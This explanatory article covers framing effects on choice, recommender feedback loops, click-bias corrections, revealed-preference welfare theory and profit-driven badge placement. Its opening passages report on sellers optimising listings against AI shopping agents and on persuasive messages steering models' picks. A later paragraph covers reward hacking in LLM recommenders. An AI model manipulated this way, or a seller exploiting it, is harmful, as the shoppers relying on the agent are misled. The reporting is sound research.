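Sellers can exploit a model's tendencies by testing a listing on it thousands of times before publishing. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI model rewrite one product's description in each category without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but the most successful added 23.6 points. A seller would have to repeat the testing for each model and after each update.

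### What newer models have fixed

Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes. When one of several identical products was 1% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose it in over 63% of trials and GPT-4o in 25%. GPT-4.1 failed to choose a slightly cheaper product in about 9%. The latest models that Allouah and colleagues tested also followed instructions about budget, colour and brand almost without error. Small differences in ratings were harder, and Claude Sonnet 4 still failed to choose a product rated 0.1 stars higher in 29% of trials.

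Some of the newer models are also less affected by product order. In Cherep and colleagues' pairs with identical ratings and prices, GPT-4o was 39.5 percentage points less likely to choose the product it viewed first. For GPT-5, the difference was 5.1 points and not statistically significant. Wadi and Ma found that, for every model that penalized listings in the middle, more reasoning effort reduced the penalty. More capable models were less prone to herding, and GPT-5's herding was close to the human level when the most popular songs were at the top.

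Persuasive messages still worked, however. When ratings and prices were identical, they changed GPT-5's choices by 53.3 points, not much less than the 62.1 points for GPT-4o. Instructions from the user can reduce this effect. It almost disappeared when Cherep and colleagues told a subset of the models that the user didn't trust expert recommendations. When they said the user valued expert advice highly, the models followed the messages nearly every time.

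Most of the shopping experiments used models released in 2024 and 2025, which AI companies have since replaced. The framing effects these experiments measured may not apply to the agents people use now.

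## Recommender systems that learn from choices they have framed

A recommender system predicts what each person will like from records of what people have chosen before. Those choices partly reflect the system's own earlier recommendations, which creates a feedback loop:

1. The system ranks the items, or marks some of them with a badge or a recommendation.
2. People choose, partly because of the ranking and the marks.
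3. The platform logs their choices as evidence of what they like.
4. The platform retrains the system on the log, and the new version ranks and marks the items again.

A model fitted to choices people made when some items carried a badge can count the badge's effect as popularity. If the recommender system repeatedly refits the model and uses it to assign badges, the same error also determines which item gets the next badge.

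### How a badge can become permanent

Suppose a shop sells the three pairs of headphones, a, b and c, with base weights of 5, 3 and 2. Each week it gives a badge to the pair that sold best the week before. As in the earlier example, a badge adds 2 to the weight of a, 3 to the weight of b and 1.5 to the weight of c.

| Badge this week | Share of a | Share of b | Share of c | Badge next week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
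| nothing | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | a |
| a | 58.3% | 25.0% | 16.7% | a |
| b | 38.5% | 46.2% | 15.4% | b |
| c | 43.5% | 26.1% | 30.4% | a |

If item b starts with the badge, it outsells item a by 6 to 5 and keeps the badge permanently, although item a would outsell item b if no item had a badge. A "best-seller" label on item b would still be accurate every week.

In general, an item x keeps the badge when its framed weight exceeds every rival's unframed weight:

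u(x) + v(x) > u(y) for every other item y.

The item with the highest base weight always meets this condition. Any other item meets it if the badge adds more than the gap between its base weight and the highest one. Item b meets it because the badge adds 3 and the gap is 2, but item c does not, because the badge adds 1.5 and the gap is 3.

The shop could have avoided the problem by starting with a week without badges, which item a would have won. *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* describes a similar hope behind popularity rankings, that good items become popular early and the ranking then makes them easier to find. But item a might not have been on sale at the start. If the shop first sold only b and c, b would have earned the badge fairly, and a newcomer would then need a weight above 6, twice b's weight, to take it away.

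Chance can also move the badge from b to a, but mainly in small shops. With 100 buyers a week, a would outsell b by luck in about one week in five, and would then almost certainly keep the badge. With 1,000 buyers a week, we would expect a to outsell b about once in five years, and with 10,000, practically never.

These calculations assume that people's tastes stay the same. Aridor and colleagues point out that consumers may create a second loop, since what they learn from a recommended film may lead them to watch similar ones later. In that case, even the base weights would come to reflect past recommendations.

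### What simulations of the loop have found

Real platforms have far more items and recommend different ones to different people, which makes this kind of lock-in harder to spot. Outside researchers can rarely get the data they need, so most simulate the loop.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017), an early simulation with 100 users, compared recommender systems that trained once with systems that retrained in every period. When the system trained only once, similar users became slightly more alike in what they consumed, then returned to the level of similarity that ideal recommendations would produce. With repeated retraining, they became more alike than they would have under ideal recommendations, without getting items they valued more. The users who got the least value from their recommendations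 were generally those whose choices had moved closest to their nearest neighbour's.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, later ran simulations based on Amazon customers' real purchase records. They found that the feedback loop made each person's purchases more varied but concentrated total demand on a few popular products. Both can happen at once if everyone starts buying the same additional products.

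The same group revised the first half of this finding a few months later. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated two years of Amazon shopping and Last.fm listening, with the recommender retrained monthly. Simulated users who followed recommendations more often did tend to end up with more varied choices than those who followed them less. But over the two years, individual variety fell in every group. The decline was similar however often users followed recommendations, so the recommender may not be the main cause. When the simulated users chose for themselves, they also drew mostly on popular items and items they had chosen before.

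The evidence on concentration is clearer, at least for Amazon. Barlacchi and colleagues measured it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items sell equally and close to 1 when a few items account for nearly all sales. Under one algorithm, the coefficient was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody always did. Under three of the eight algorithms, the average overlap between two customers' purchases more than doubled. On Last.fm, overlap rose by 15% at most, so the effect depends heavily on the algorithm and the catalogue.

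These comparisons combine the effect of recommending with the effect of retraining. In *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026) separated the two by running each algorithm once with weekly retraining and once with training only at the start. They used GPS records of daily schedules to simulate where thousands of residents of four US metropolitan areas would eat over about three years. Between 5% and 30% of food venues ended up with no visits from the simulated residents without retraining, compared with 21% to 71% with it. Retraining accounted for 55–75% of the lost venues and raised the Gini coefficient of visits by 6–15%.

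The system learned only from the previous four months, so it stopped recommending any venue that had received no visits in that time. Those venues were locked out, the reverse of what happened in the badge example. In the main simulation, residents followed a recommendation on every food trip. In a real city, the system would probably drop fewer venues, because people also find restaurants on their own and those visits would put a venue back into the data.

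Two of the algorithms, which relied mostly on other people's visits, made residents' choices of venue 4.4 to 6.2 times as similar as in the real data. Weng and colleagues also tested a remedy that gives less popular venues extra points in the ranking. In Boston, it reduced the number of unvisited venues by 54–75% while making the system at most 15% less accurate at predicting where people had really gone. Some of that lost accuracy may matter to residents, who would get more suggestions that don't fit their habits.

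Platforms often choose between algorithms by testing how well each one predicts past choices. This test cannot detect the effects of retraining. Chaney and colleagues add that if people made those choices while using a recommender, the test favours algorithms similar to that recommender.

One recommender can also learn from another. In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models to recommend products, using a conventional recommender's scores as rewards. In four tests, the number of different products ranked first for at least one user fell by 36–80%. In one test, on beauty products with 15,750 users, it fell from 1,317 to 837, while the share of users whose next product was in their top ten hardly changed (8.5% before training and 8.4% after). The conventional recommender put 3,407 different products first when it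 ranked them itself, so a lack of variety in its own rankings does not explain the drop.

Li and colleagues traced part of the narrowing to each product's average score across users, which rewards a model for recommending the same products to everyone. Subtracting this average before training produced 1.5 to 4.1 times as many different first choices, with similar accuracy. However, the subtraction removes a popular product's advantage whether it scores well because people like it or because it was promoted in the past.

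### A loop on a video platform

A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms offers more direct evidence. Luo, Yao and Zhang studied a 2022 campaign of videos in which celebrities reminded people to go to sleep (*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, 2026). For about a week, the platform boosted these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. Each of these users received at most one boosted reminder, while a typical user's feed contains about 400 videos a day.

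The campaign backfired. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign and was still 3.6–6.9% higher than in the control group over the next eight weeks. Total use rose by 2.2% and was then about 1% higher for six weeks.

Luo and colleagues think the system had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it got little evidence to correct its estimate. The boost supplied that evidence, and the system changed its recommendations. After the campaign, the share of recommended videos that were about games was 3.9% larger than in the control group. The share for anime was 2.5% larger, and the share for books was 2.4% smaller.

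But the researchers could not freeze the algorithm to see what would have happened without retraining. People who stayed up late during the campaign might have kept the habit, and the system might then have adapted to what they watched at night. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6% after the campaign, less than we might expect if the system had learned that viewers liked it. The estimates also imply that when the boost led people to see a single short reminder, the reminder nearly doubled their late-night use that week, which seems surprisingly large. The experiment shows that a brief promotion can have effects that last for weeks, but how much of this came from retraining is less clear.

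### Showing some items at random

In the headphones example, the shop could end the lock-in by hiding the badge from a few visitors at random and using only their purchases to decide which headphones get it next. It would have to exclude other purchases because b would stay ahead in the combined sales. Visitors who don't see the badge buy a and b in a ratio of 5 to 3, so after 75 of their purchases, a would be ahead with a probability of about 97%. If the shop hid the badge from 5% of visitors, reaching 75 purchases would take about 1,500 sales in total.

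Recommending items at random, which engineers call exploration, is harder with a large catalogue because each item has to be shown to some people, and some of them won't like it. However, *Online Matching (2023)* describes a test in which giving recently uploaded videos extra exposure increased the number of videos that users could discover and reduced overall engagement by only 0.05%.

The benefits of exploration are difficult to measure with an ordinary experiment. If one group of users tries out new videos, the system learns which ones are good and recommends them to the control group too. *Online Matching* therefore divided the videos as well as the users, so that each group could benefit only from its own exploration. *Long-Term Value of Exploration (2023)* used the same approach in a three-month study on a very large short-video platform. It found that exploration made new and less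 popular videos easier to discover, and that the wider selection improved users' long-term experience.

Other parts of a platform can undo these gains. *Breaking the Loop (2026)* compared six ways of bringing more new music to the YouTube Music homepage, including exploration and changes to the training data. It warns that the filters and other ranking stages also adapt when new songs get more exposure, which can amplify or cancel the effect.

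A platform may be able to find unframed choices without randomising anything. *Bridging Passive and Active (2026)* reports on an app that suggests ways to start a conversation. Its developers trained the system on queries users had typed themselves as well as suggestions they had clicked. The number of different suggestions the app showed rose by 30.65%, and the number of days people used it rose by 0.04%. This is good evidence of greater variety, but little evidence that the suggestions were better.

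### Weighting clicks by exposure

Another approach is to correct the existing log. Inverse-probability weighting divides each click by the probability that the person saw the item, so clicks on items that few people saw count for more.

Suppose 1,000 people visit a page with item b at the top and item a at the bottom. Of these visitors, 80% look at the top item and 20% look at the bottom one. Of the people who look at a, 50% want it and click, compared with 30% of those who look at b.

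| | b, at the top | a, at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| People who look | 800 | 200 |
| Clicks | 240 | 100 |
| Weight of each click | 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 | 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 |
| Weighted clicks | 300 | 500 |

The raw clicks make b look more than twice as popular as a. The weighted clicks show how many people would click each item if everyone looked at both.

The method needs an accurate probability that each item was seen, and none of these probabilities can be zero, because an item that nobody saw has no clicks to weight. Small probabilities also make the results unreliable. If only 1% of visitors looked at the bottom item, it would get about five clicks, each counted as 100. The estimate would still average 500, but with a standard error of about 220.

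A more basic limitation is that the method corrects only for framing's effect on attention. In the badge example, everyone compares all three pairs of headphones whether or not any have badges. The probability of seeing each pair is therefore 1, so the weights change nothing and b still outsells a by 6 to 5. Weighting can compensate for clicks lost because people overlooked an item, but it cannot remove purchases made because a badge made the item more appealing. In the MovieLens experiment, mere exposure accounted for less than half of the effect of recommendations, so correcting for exposure would have left most of the effect in the data.

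In *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020) prove a related result for rankings. They consider trust bias, where people click on an item they don't want because it is ranked highly and they trust the ranking. If 40% of the people who look at b without wanting it click on it because it is at the top, that adds 224 clicks to the original 240. The weighted total for b rises to 580, which puts it ahead of a.

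Vardasbi and colleagues show that, in general, no choice of weights removes trust bias unless the analyst already knows how relevant the items are. For example, reducing the weight for the top position to about 0.65 would bring b back to 300. But an item that nobody wanted would get 320 clicks at the top, and no positive weight can turn 320 into zero.

The proposed solution is to first subtract the 320 clicks that even an unwanted item would get, which leaves b with 144. Wanting the top item raises the chance of a click from 32% to 80%, a difference of 0.48, so dividing 144 by 0.48 gives the correct figure of 300.

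This correction requires an estimate of how many extra clicks each position produces. It also assumes that trust affects all items in a given position in the same way. A badge may help some products much more than others, as it does in the headphones example, so the shop would need to observe each product with and without the badge.

### Separating position from relevance

Many companies instead use a two-tower model, which estimates the effects of position and relevance together. One neural network scores each position, another scores each item, and the sum of the two scores determines the predicted chance of a click. After training, the platform ranks items by the item score alone.

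Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, worked out when click data can separate an item's appeal from the effect of its position. Suppose a model predicts clicks by adding a position score to an item score. If b is always at the top and a is always second, we can add 1 to the top position's score and subtract 1 from b's score without changing any predicted click. Both versions fit the data equally well, even if one ranks a first and the other ranks b first. Showing the same item in both positions would show which version is right. In longer lists, items that appear in more than one position must link all the positions, directly or through other positions. Showing similar items in different positions can also work, provided that the model gives similar items similar scores.

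Even with enough overlap, the estimates can be wrong if the model describes people's behaviour incorrectly. For example, if the old ranking used information about items that the new model doesn't have, the new model's estimate of the effect of position may include some of the items' appeal. In simulations by Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, these errors grew as the old ranking became less random. Giving more weight to items in positions where they had rarely appeared reduced the errors, but did not help when the old ranking had never varied.

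Greminger (2021), in *Heterogeneous Position Effects and the Power of Rankings*, found that a higher position on Expedia adds more demand for cheap and attractive hotels than for others. A model that assumes a higher position adds the same number of clicks to every item would therefore be wrong.

Corrections that work in simulations may also work less well in practice. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, tested several on data from the Chinese search engine Baidu. The corrections reliably improved click predictions, but did not consistently improve rankings when measured against expert judgments. Baidu users did click much more on results near the top, so there was a bias to correct. The experts may have preferred different results than ordinary users did, and only about 13% of the queries they judged appeared in the training data. Even so,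 better click predictions alone do not show that a system has learned what people want.

### Setting items aside

A platform can also choose some items at random and never promote them, as the MovieLens researchers did with their control films. Comparing these items with similar promoted ones measures the whole effect of recommendation, whether it works through attention, value or information.

This gives an average effect for the group, but the shop needs to know how well b in particular would have done without promotion. To find that out, the platform would have to move items in and out of the group.

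The comparison can also exaggerate the effect when items compete. Suppose two equally popular products share a market and the platform promotes one of them, doubling its weight. The promoted product's share of sales rises from a half to two-thirds, an increase of a third. But the other product's share falls to one-third, so comparing the two products makes it look as if promotion doubles sales.

The log also reflects those lost sales. If the platform retrains its recommender without recording which items it had set aside, the recommender will treat their low sales as a sign that people don't like them and may keep ranking them lower after the experiment ends.

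## Judging what people want when frames change their choices

A platform could measure the effect of every badge and still not know which choices show what people want. Suppose a shopper buys headphones x when nothing has a badge and y when only y has one. If the shopper had overlooked y until the badge appeared, the purchase with the badge is the better guide to what they want, even though the purchase without one may seem more trustworthy.

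### Ranking options only when every frame agrees

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame. This lets them avoid choosing between the two purchases. If a person has a separate ranking under each frame, x must be above y in all of them.

In the frame-dependent utility model, the hardest test for x is a page where y has a badge and x does not. The criterion therefore ranks x above y exactly when

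u(x) > u(y) + v(y).

Among the three pairs of headphones, the criterion can rank only x and z. It puts x above z because x is worth 5 without a badge and z is worth only 3.5 with one. It cannot rank x against y, because y wins when only y has a badge. It also cannot rank y against z, because z with a badge beats y without one by 3.5 to 3 when x is out of stock.

The criterion never overrules a choice, since anything a person picks from a menu under some frame counts as one of the best options on that menu. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other criterion with this property ranks more pairs of options. They also prove that it never produces a cycle, such as ranking x above y, y above z and z above x, if we know what the person would choose from every menu.

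But the criterion can't rank options when framing matters most. In the two-option market discussed earlier, 70% of shoppers choose a when only a has a badge, and 10% do when only b has one. The criterion can't rank a and b for the 60% who switch. If the Luce formula describes one person's changing choices, every option has some chance of being chosen, so the criterion can't rank any of them.

Bernheim and Rangel would fill some of these gaps by discarding choices that people made while misperceiving their options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left, step into the road and get hit by a car coming from the right. Stepping into the road doesn't show that these visitors wanted to be hit. Similarly, evidence that our shopper had overlooked y would justify ignoring the purchase of x. That evidence has to come from something other than the purchases, such as a test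 of what the shopper knew.

They are more sceptical of counting frames and going with the option chosen in most of them. The headphones shopper picks x on six of the eight possible pages, but a shop could reverse the count by inventing more kinds of badge for y. A rare frame may also be the one that explains the options best. Asking people which of their own choices should count doesn't settle the matter either, because their answer is another choice and may depend on how we ask.

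Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, propose a way to judge which option is better for a person whose choice depends on the frame. They assume that the person chooses as they should under one of the frames, but that an observer doesn't know which one. Suppose x seems worth 5 in both frames, while y seems worth 6 with a badge and 3 without it. If the observer thinks there is a probability p that the value with the badge is the right one, y is worth 3 + 3p on average, which exceeds 5 if p is more than two-thirds. An observer who cannot settle on a probability might instead compare the worst cases, 5 for x and 3 for y, and favour x. Both calculations require values that we can compare across frames, and the probability is the observer's judgement, not the shopper's.

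Naik and Reck also discuss an objection by Masatlioglu and co-authors. Someone may prefer y to x but notice only x whenever both are available. That person's choices never conflict, so the criterion wrongly ranks x above y.

### When framed choices look like one ranking

Salant and Rubinstein consider an analyst who knows that frames affect choices but has no record of the frames. For each menu, the analyst can list only the options that the person has picked at some point. They ask when these lists would look as if they came from a single ranking.

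Suppose the person chooses by a ranking that may differ from frame to frame. Salant and Rubinstein prove that the lists fit a single ranking, possibly with gaps, exactly when such frames could have produced them and one further condition holds. If the person picks an option from each of two menus under some frame, they must also pick it from the combined menu under some frame.

The frame-dependent utility model meets this condition, because an option chosen from both menus will also be chosen from the combined menu if it is the only one with a badge. For the headphones, the analyst would infer that the person prefers x to z but has no settled preference between y and either x or z. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion gives the same ranking.

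A ranking in which any two options are either ranked or tied requires a stronger condition. If the person picks z from a menu that includes y, and picks y from another menu, they must also pick z from the combined menu under some frame. The headphones shopper fails this test because they pick z over y when z has the badge, and y over x when y has the badge, but never pick z when x is available.

Some behaviour fits no ranking, even one with gaps. In one of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, a person picks the best available option in a good mood and the worst in a bad mood. If x is the best, y the middle option and z the worst, the person picks y over x in a bad mood and y over z in a good mood, but never picks y when all three are available.

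A ranking that fits perfectly can still mislead. Suppose the person from the earlier example, who notices items in a fixed order, examines a different number of them each day. Without that number, the analyst would rank x above y only if the person both likes x more and notices it first. The analyst's lists would be the same if the order of noticing and the order of liking were swapped. Recording the number lets the analyst tell the two orders apart, because the choice shows which of two items the person notices first when they examine only one, and which they prefer when they examine both.

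### Whether choices show well-being

In a companion chapter, *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) distinguish the ranking that describes someone's behaviour from the person's mental preferences, which reflect their well-being. They imagine someone who always chooses whatever makes them least happy. This person's choices are consistent, but an economist who treated them as a guide to well-being would rank the options in reverse order.

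In a less extreme example, an employer receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and picks candidate A because that file is on top, ignoring the contents. An observer wrongly concludes that the employer thinks A is better. This objection matters more in practice because position has large effects on real choices, as the Expedia hotel experiment showed. Someone who always saw the same hotel at the top could choose it consistently without liking it best.

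Bernheim and Rangel argue that choices deserve respect because they are choices, not because they reveal something else, and they don't claim to measure well-being. This avoids having to decide what someone's true utility is, but a parent or doctor who asks what is good for someone usually wants to know more than what that person would pick. Rubinstein and Salant add that people have preferences that no choice could reveal. For example, two players may both prefer the outcome in which both pick a to the one in which both pick b, but neither can choose the other's move.

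### Learning from people whom the frame does not move

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, start from the people who would make the same choice under either frame. We usually see each person under only one frame, so we can't identify these consistent choosers individually. But we can count them if four assumptions hold:

- The frame doesn't change which option a person prefers.
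- Chance, or something equally unrelated to people's preferences, determines who sees which frame.
- People who would choose the same option under both frames prefer that option.
- The frame never pushes anyone away from the option it marks.

Under these assumptions, anyone who goes against the frame is a consistent chooser. The two-option market therefore has the same groups as before: 10% of shoppers always choose a, 30% always choose b and 60% follow the badge. Among the consistent choosers, the share who prefer a is

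10 / (10 + 30) = 25%.

The fourth assumption matters because some people may distrust badges. If 5% of shoppers always avoid the option with the badge, they account for 5 of the 10 points for a and 5 of the 30 points for b. Removing them leaves 5 points for a and 25 for b, which lowers a's share from 25% to 17%. Ignoring such people always moves the estimate towards a half, so the true share here is at most 25%.

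We can't tell from this what the 60% want. They could all prefer a or all prefer b, so the share of the whole population that prefers a could be anywhere from 10% to 70%. To narrow this range, we need an assumption about how the people who follow the frame differ from those who don't.

The simplest assumption, though often an implausible one, is that people whose choices change with the frame have the same preferences as those who choose consistently, in which case 25% of everyone prefers a. People who care a lot about getting a will make the effort to resist a badge on b. If a's supporters tend to feel more strongly than b's, a's supporters will therefore be overrepresented among the consistent choosers.

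The error can be large, as in the attention example with unprompted shares of 80% and 20%. Half the shoppers in that example prefer a, but many overlook b. Of every 100 shoppers, 40 choose a and 10 choose b regardless of which option has the badge, so 80% of these consistent choosers prefer a. Among the other 50, who follow the badge, only 20% prefer a. Applying the consistent choosers' preferences to everyone would put the share who prefer a at 80%, when it is actually 50%.

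A weaker assumption is that consistent and inconsistent choosers have the same preferences if they are similar in age, income and so on. We can then calculate the consistent choosers' preferences within each group of similar people and average the results across the whole population.

Another approach is to change how easily the frame sways people without changing what they prefer, perhaps by giving them more time. In a hypothetical example from Goldin and Reck, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. Under better decision-making conditions, the figures become 45% and 50%, so the share of consistent choosers rises from 75% to 95%. A quarter of the newly consistent customers (5 of the 20 percentage points) prefer sharing, compared with 53% of those who were consistent all along. The method still doesn't reveal the preferences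 of the 5% who follow the default even under the better conditions.

### An application to pensions

Goldin and Reck applied their method to a US company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically in April 1998. Participation was 49.1% when employees had to opt in and 85.9% when they had to opt out. So 63.2% of employees were consistent choosers, and 77.7% of those preferred to take part. The table shows how conclusions about the other employees depend on our assumptions.

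| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who prefer to take part | Share of all employees who prefer to take part |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| Same preferences as consistent choosers | 78% | 78% |
| Same preferences as consistent choosers of similar pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| They follow the default because they have less at stake than others in their group | 56% | 69% |

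The assumption in the second row is hard to defend, because groups with more consistent choosers were also keener on the plan. The last two assumptions are more plausible, and the gap between their estimates is modest for the workforce as a whole. But the gap is larger for employees who follow the default, whom the policy affects most. A large majority of them would want to take part under the second-to-last assumption, but only a slight majority would under the last.

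All of these figures depend on the assumption that consistent choosers know what is good for them. Someone who turns down the plan under both defaults because retirement feels far away counts as preferring not to save. The method can correct only for mistakes that change with the frame.

### Why the reason for a frame's effect matters

In the two-option market, 60% of shoppers choose option a when neither option has a badge, and 40% choose it when both do. Both figures fall within the range of 10% to 70%, so we can't tell from Goldin and Reck's assumptions which is closer to what people want. To decide, we need to know how the badge works.

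If badges only reveal overlooked options, we should trust the page where both options have one, because everyone compares them there. Removing the badges would make choices worse, even though the page would look more neutral. (Attention cannot be the whole explanation in this market, which failed the earlier test of the attention model.)

If badges add appeal, whether a badge leaves the shopper better off depends on whether that appeal lasts. When a badge raises the value of y from 3 to 6, the headphones shopper chooses y over x, which is worth 5. The shopper gains 1 if they go on enjoying y more because of the endorsement, but loses 2 if the added appeal disappears when the parcel arrives. The purchase is the same in both cases, so we would have to find out how satisfied the shopper is later.

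If badges provide accurate information, choices made with badges are usually the better guide to what people want. *Framing, Information, and Welfare* (Caplin and Martin, 2020) shows how to test, without assuming what people prefer, whether one frame leads to better-informed choices than another. The analyst must know the relevant facts about the options and assume that the frame changes what people understand but not what they like.

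Judging what people want is simplest when one option is better for everyone. Caplin and Martin cite a health insurance experiment in which 48% of participants chose a plan that was worse than another available plan. Describing deductibles in plain language reduced that share to 18%. They also describe two lotteries that Tversky and Kahneman presented in different ways. When the descriptions made it easy to compare the prizes colour by colour, all 88 participants chose the better lottery. When the descriptions combined outcomes with the same prize, 58% of another 124 participants chose the worse one, though hardly anyone would say that they preferred less money.

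When a choice involves trade-offs, as most do, a frame that looks helpful can do harm. In Caplin and Martin's hypothetical example, employees choose between a cheaper health plan and a more expensive one. The more expensive plan sometimes offers better access to doctors and otherwise offers the same access.

| Share choosing the cheaper plan | Ordinary description | Plain-language description |
|---|---|---|
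| Same access to doctors | 80% | 90% |
| Expensive plan has better access | 20% | 70% |

The plain-language description leads more people to choose the cheaper plan, which is an improvement when access is the same. But it also makes people respond much less to a difference in access. With the ordinary description, most employees switch to the expensive plan when it has better doctors, which suggests they think the doctors are worth the money.

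We can confirm that the ordinary description is better by randomly switching some of the choices people made under it. If a random 3.3% of the people who chose the cheaper plan switched to the expensive one, and a random 63.3% of those who chose the expensive plan switched to the cheaper one, we would get exactly the figures in the plain-language column. Random switching can't make choices better informed, so the ordinary description is at least as good for any preferences consistent with the data.

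This scrambling test doesn't detect every case in which one frame is better, so Caplin and Martin also provide a more complete test. In the health-plan setting, it can rank the two frames in about two-thirds of the possible datasets consistent with people choosing sensibly given what they know. Applying it to badges would require knowing when the endorsed product was better, which a platform might learn from returns or independent tests. A misleading badge would make purchases less responsive to quality, even if it increased sales.

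### Frames that people create for themselves

People also frame their own choices, for example by setting themselves deadlines to avoid procrastinating or limiting which options they consider to avoid temptation. Dalton and Ghosal (2010), in *Decisions with Endogenous Frames*, study decisions in which a person's action changes the frame they face afterwards. They define frames broadly enough to include moods, aspirations and states of health.

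In the addiction example, smoking leads to poor health and not smoking leads to good health. The numbers measure how well off the person is.

| | In good health | In poor health |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't smoke | 1 | −1 |
| Smokes | 2 | 0 |

Someone who takes their health as given will always smoke, because smoking is worth 2 rather than 1 in good health, and 0 rather than −1 in poor health. They end up in poor health with a value of 0. If they took the effect on their health into account, they would not smoke, because not smoking would give them a value of 1.

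Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks smoking above not smoking here, because the person smokes under every frame. Goldin and Reck's method would also count the person as a consistent chooser who prefers to smoke. Dalton and Ghosal conclude that agreement across frames is not enough to show what people want when they overlook how their choices create those frames.

Changing the frame wouldn't help this smoker, who would smoke even in good health. But it can help in another of Dalton and Ghosal's examples, where someone with low aspirations sticks to the status quo, which keeps their aspirations low. This outcome is worth 1 to them. If something raised their aspirations, they would change their life, keep the higher aspirations and end up with 2. The smoker instead needs to understand how their behaviour affects their health. With the numbers in the table, it is enough for them to believe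 that their health is more likely than not to follow their behaviour.

The feedback loop in a recommender system can have a similar effect. A viewer who treats tomorrow's suggestions as fixed might choose a trashy programme every night and still prefer the suggestions they would get if they chose differently. The platform would find no inconsistency in the viewing record.

Dalton and Ghosal's argument depends on judging how well off a person is under different frames. They admit that neither the frames nor the feedback may be observable, so an outsider who overrules consistent choices on these grounds could easily make matters worse.

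### Whether a preference exists before the frame

All the methods for extending results to people who follow the frame assume that these people prefer one option and that the frame sometimes hides this preference. Many psychologists doubt this assumption and think people often construct a preference at the moment of choice, using whatever the situation makes prominent. Grüne-Yanoff cites the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who found in 1971 that people expressed inconsistent preferences between the same gambles when researchers asked about them in different ways. If the way of asking helps to create the preference, people may have no earlier preference for these methods to recover.

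It can also be unclear what an unframed choice would be. Grüne-Yanoff discusses the idea that players in a game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma may ask either "What should I do?" or "What should we do?" The first question favours betraying the other player and the second favours cooperating. A player has to think about the game in some way, and neither question is obviously neutral. A shop has the same difficulty when it lists products, because it can remove every badge but one product still has to come first.

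However, people have some preferences before anyone offers them a choice. Rubinstein and Salant give the example of liking one season more than another, even though nobody gets to choose the season. Similarly, someone with a peanut allergy wants to avoid peanuts before they see a menu. Naik and Reck therefore assume that there is something the person should choose, though an observer may never find out what it is. Their assumption allows for our ignorance of what people want, but it doesn't refute the claim that there is no preference to discover.

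The dispute affects what we should conclude about the two-option market. If the 60% who follow the badge have no preference of their own, the analysis ends with the finding that a quarter of consistent choosers prefer a. Goldin and Reck associate this position with the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. In that case, a badge could not lead the 60% away from what they wanted, though it could still cost them money or leave them with a worse product. If they do have preferences, a badge may be leading more than half the market to choose against them.

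If the 60% were given more time and better information, and then chose the same option whichever one had the badge, they would at least be capable of a stable preference. But this would not prove that they had the preference all along, since thinking about the options could have created it.

Both sides are probably right about different choices. Someone who needs headphones for studio work may reject a cheap pair however many badges it has, while someone choosing between two similar pairs may have no reason beyond the badge to pick one. A framing effect alone doesn't show that a person lacks a preference, because they may have overlooked or misunderstood an option. But the assumption that everyone has a hidden preference needs the most evidence when the options are nearly alike, which is also when a badge can most easily change the choice.

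## How platforms decide what to frame, and the rules that limit them

The platform decides which products get a badge, and it usually earns more from some sales than from others. If it cares about profit, it will consider both how much a badge raises a product's sales and how much it earns per sale. The framed Luce model combines these factors in a simple rule.

### The most profitable badge

Let m(x) be the platform's margin on option x, its profit each time someone buys x. Under the current badges, W is the total weight of all the options and Π is the average profit per purchase. A new badge on x adds v(x) to the total weight, so the average becomes

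Π′ = (W × Π + v(x) × m(x)) / (W + v(x)).

Subtracting the old average gives

Π′ − Π = v(x) × (m(x) − Π) / (W + v(x)).

If the badge has any effect, it raises profit exactly when the margin on x exceeds the current average. The size of v(x) affects how much profit changes, but not whether it goes up or down.

Suppose the three pairs of headphones, a, b and c, have their usual weights of 5, 3 and 2. Their margins are 1, 2 and 4, and a badge doubles an item's weight.

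| Badges on | Share of a | Share of b | Share of c | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 1.90 |
| a | 66.7% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 1.60 |
| b | 38.5% | 46.2% | 15.4% | 1.92 |
| c | 41.7% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 2.25 |
| b and c | 33.3% | 40.0% | 26.7% | 2.20 |

The platform makes the most money by marking c, which buyers like least. A badge on b alone would raise profit slightly, because b's margin of 2 is just above the average of 1.9. Once c has a badge, the average is 2.25, so adding a badge to b as well would lower it. With more products, the platform can add badges in order of margin, starting with the highest, and stop when the next margin is below the average.

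The rule also gives a platform a reason to favour its own products, because the platform keeps the whole margin on those but earns only a commission on other sellers' products.

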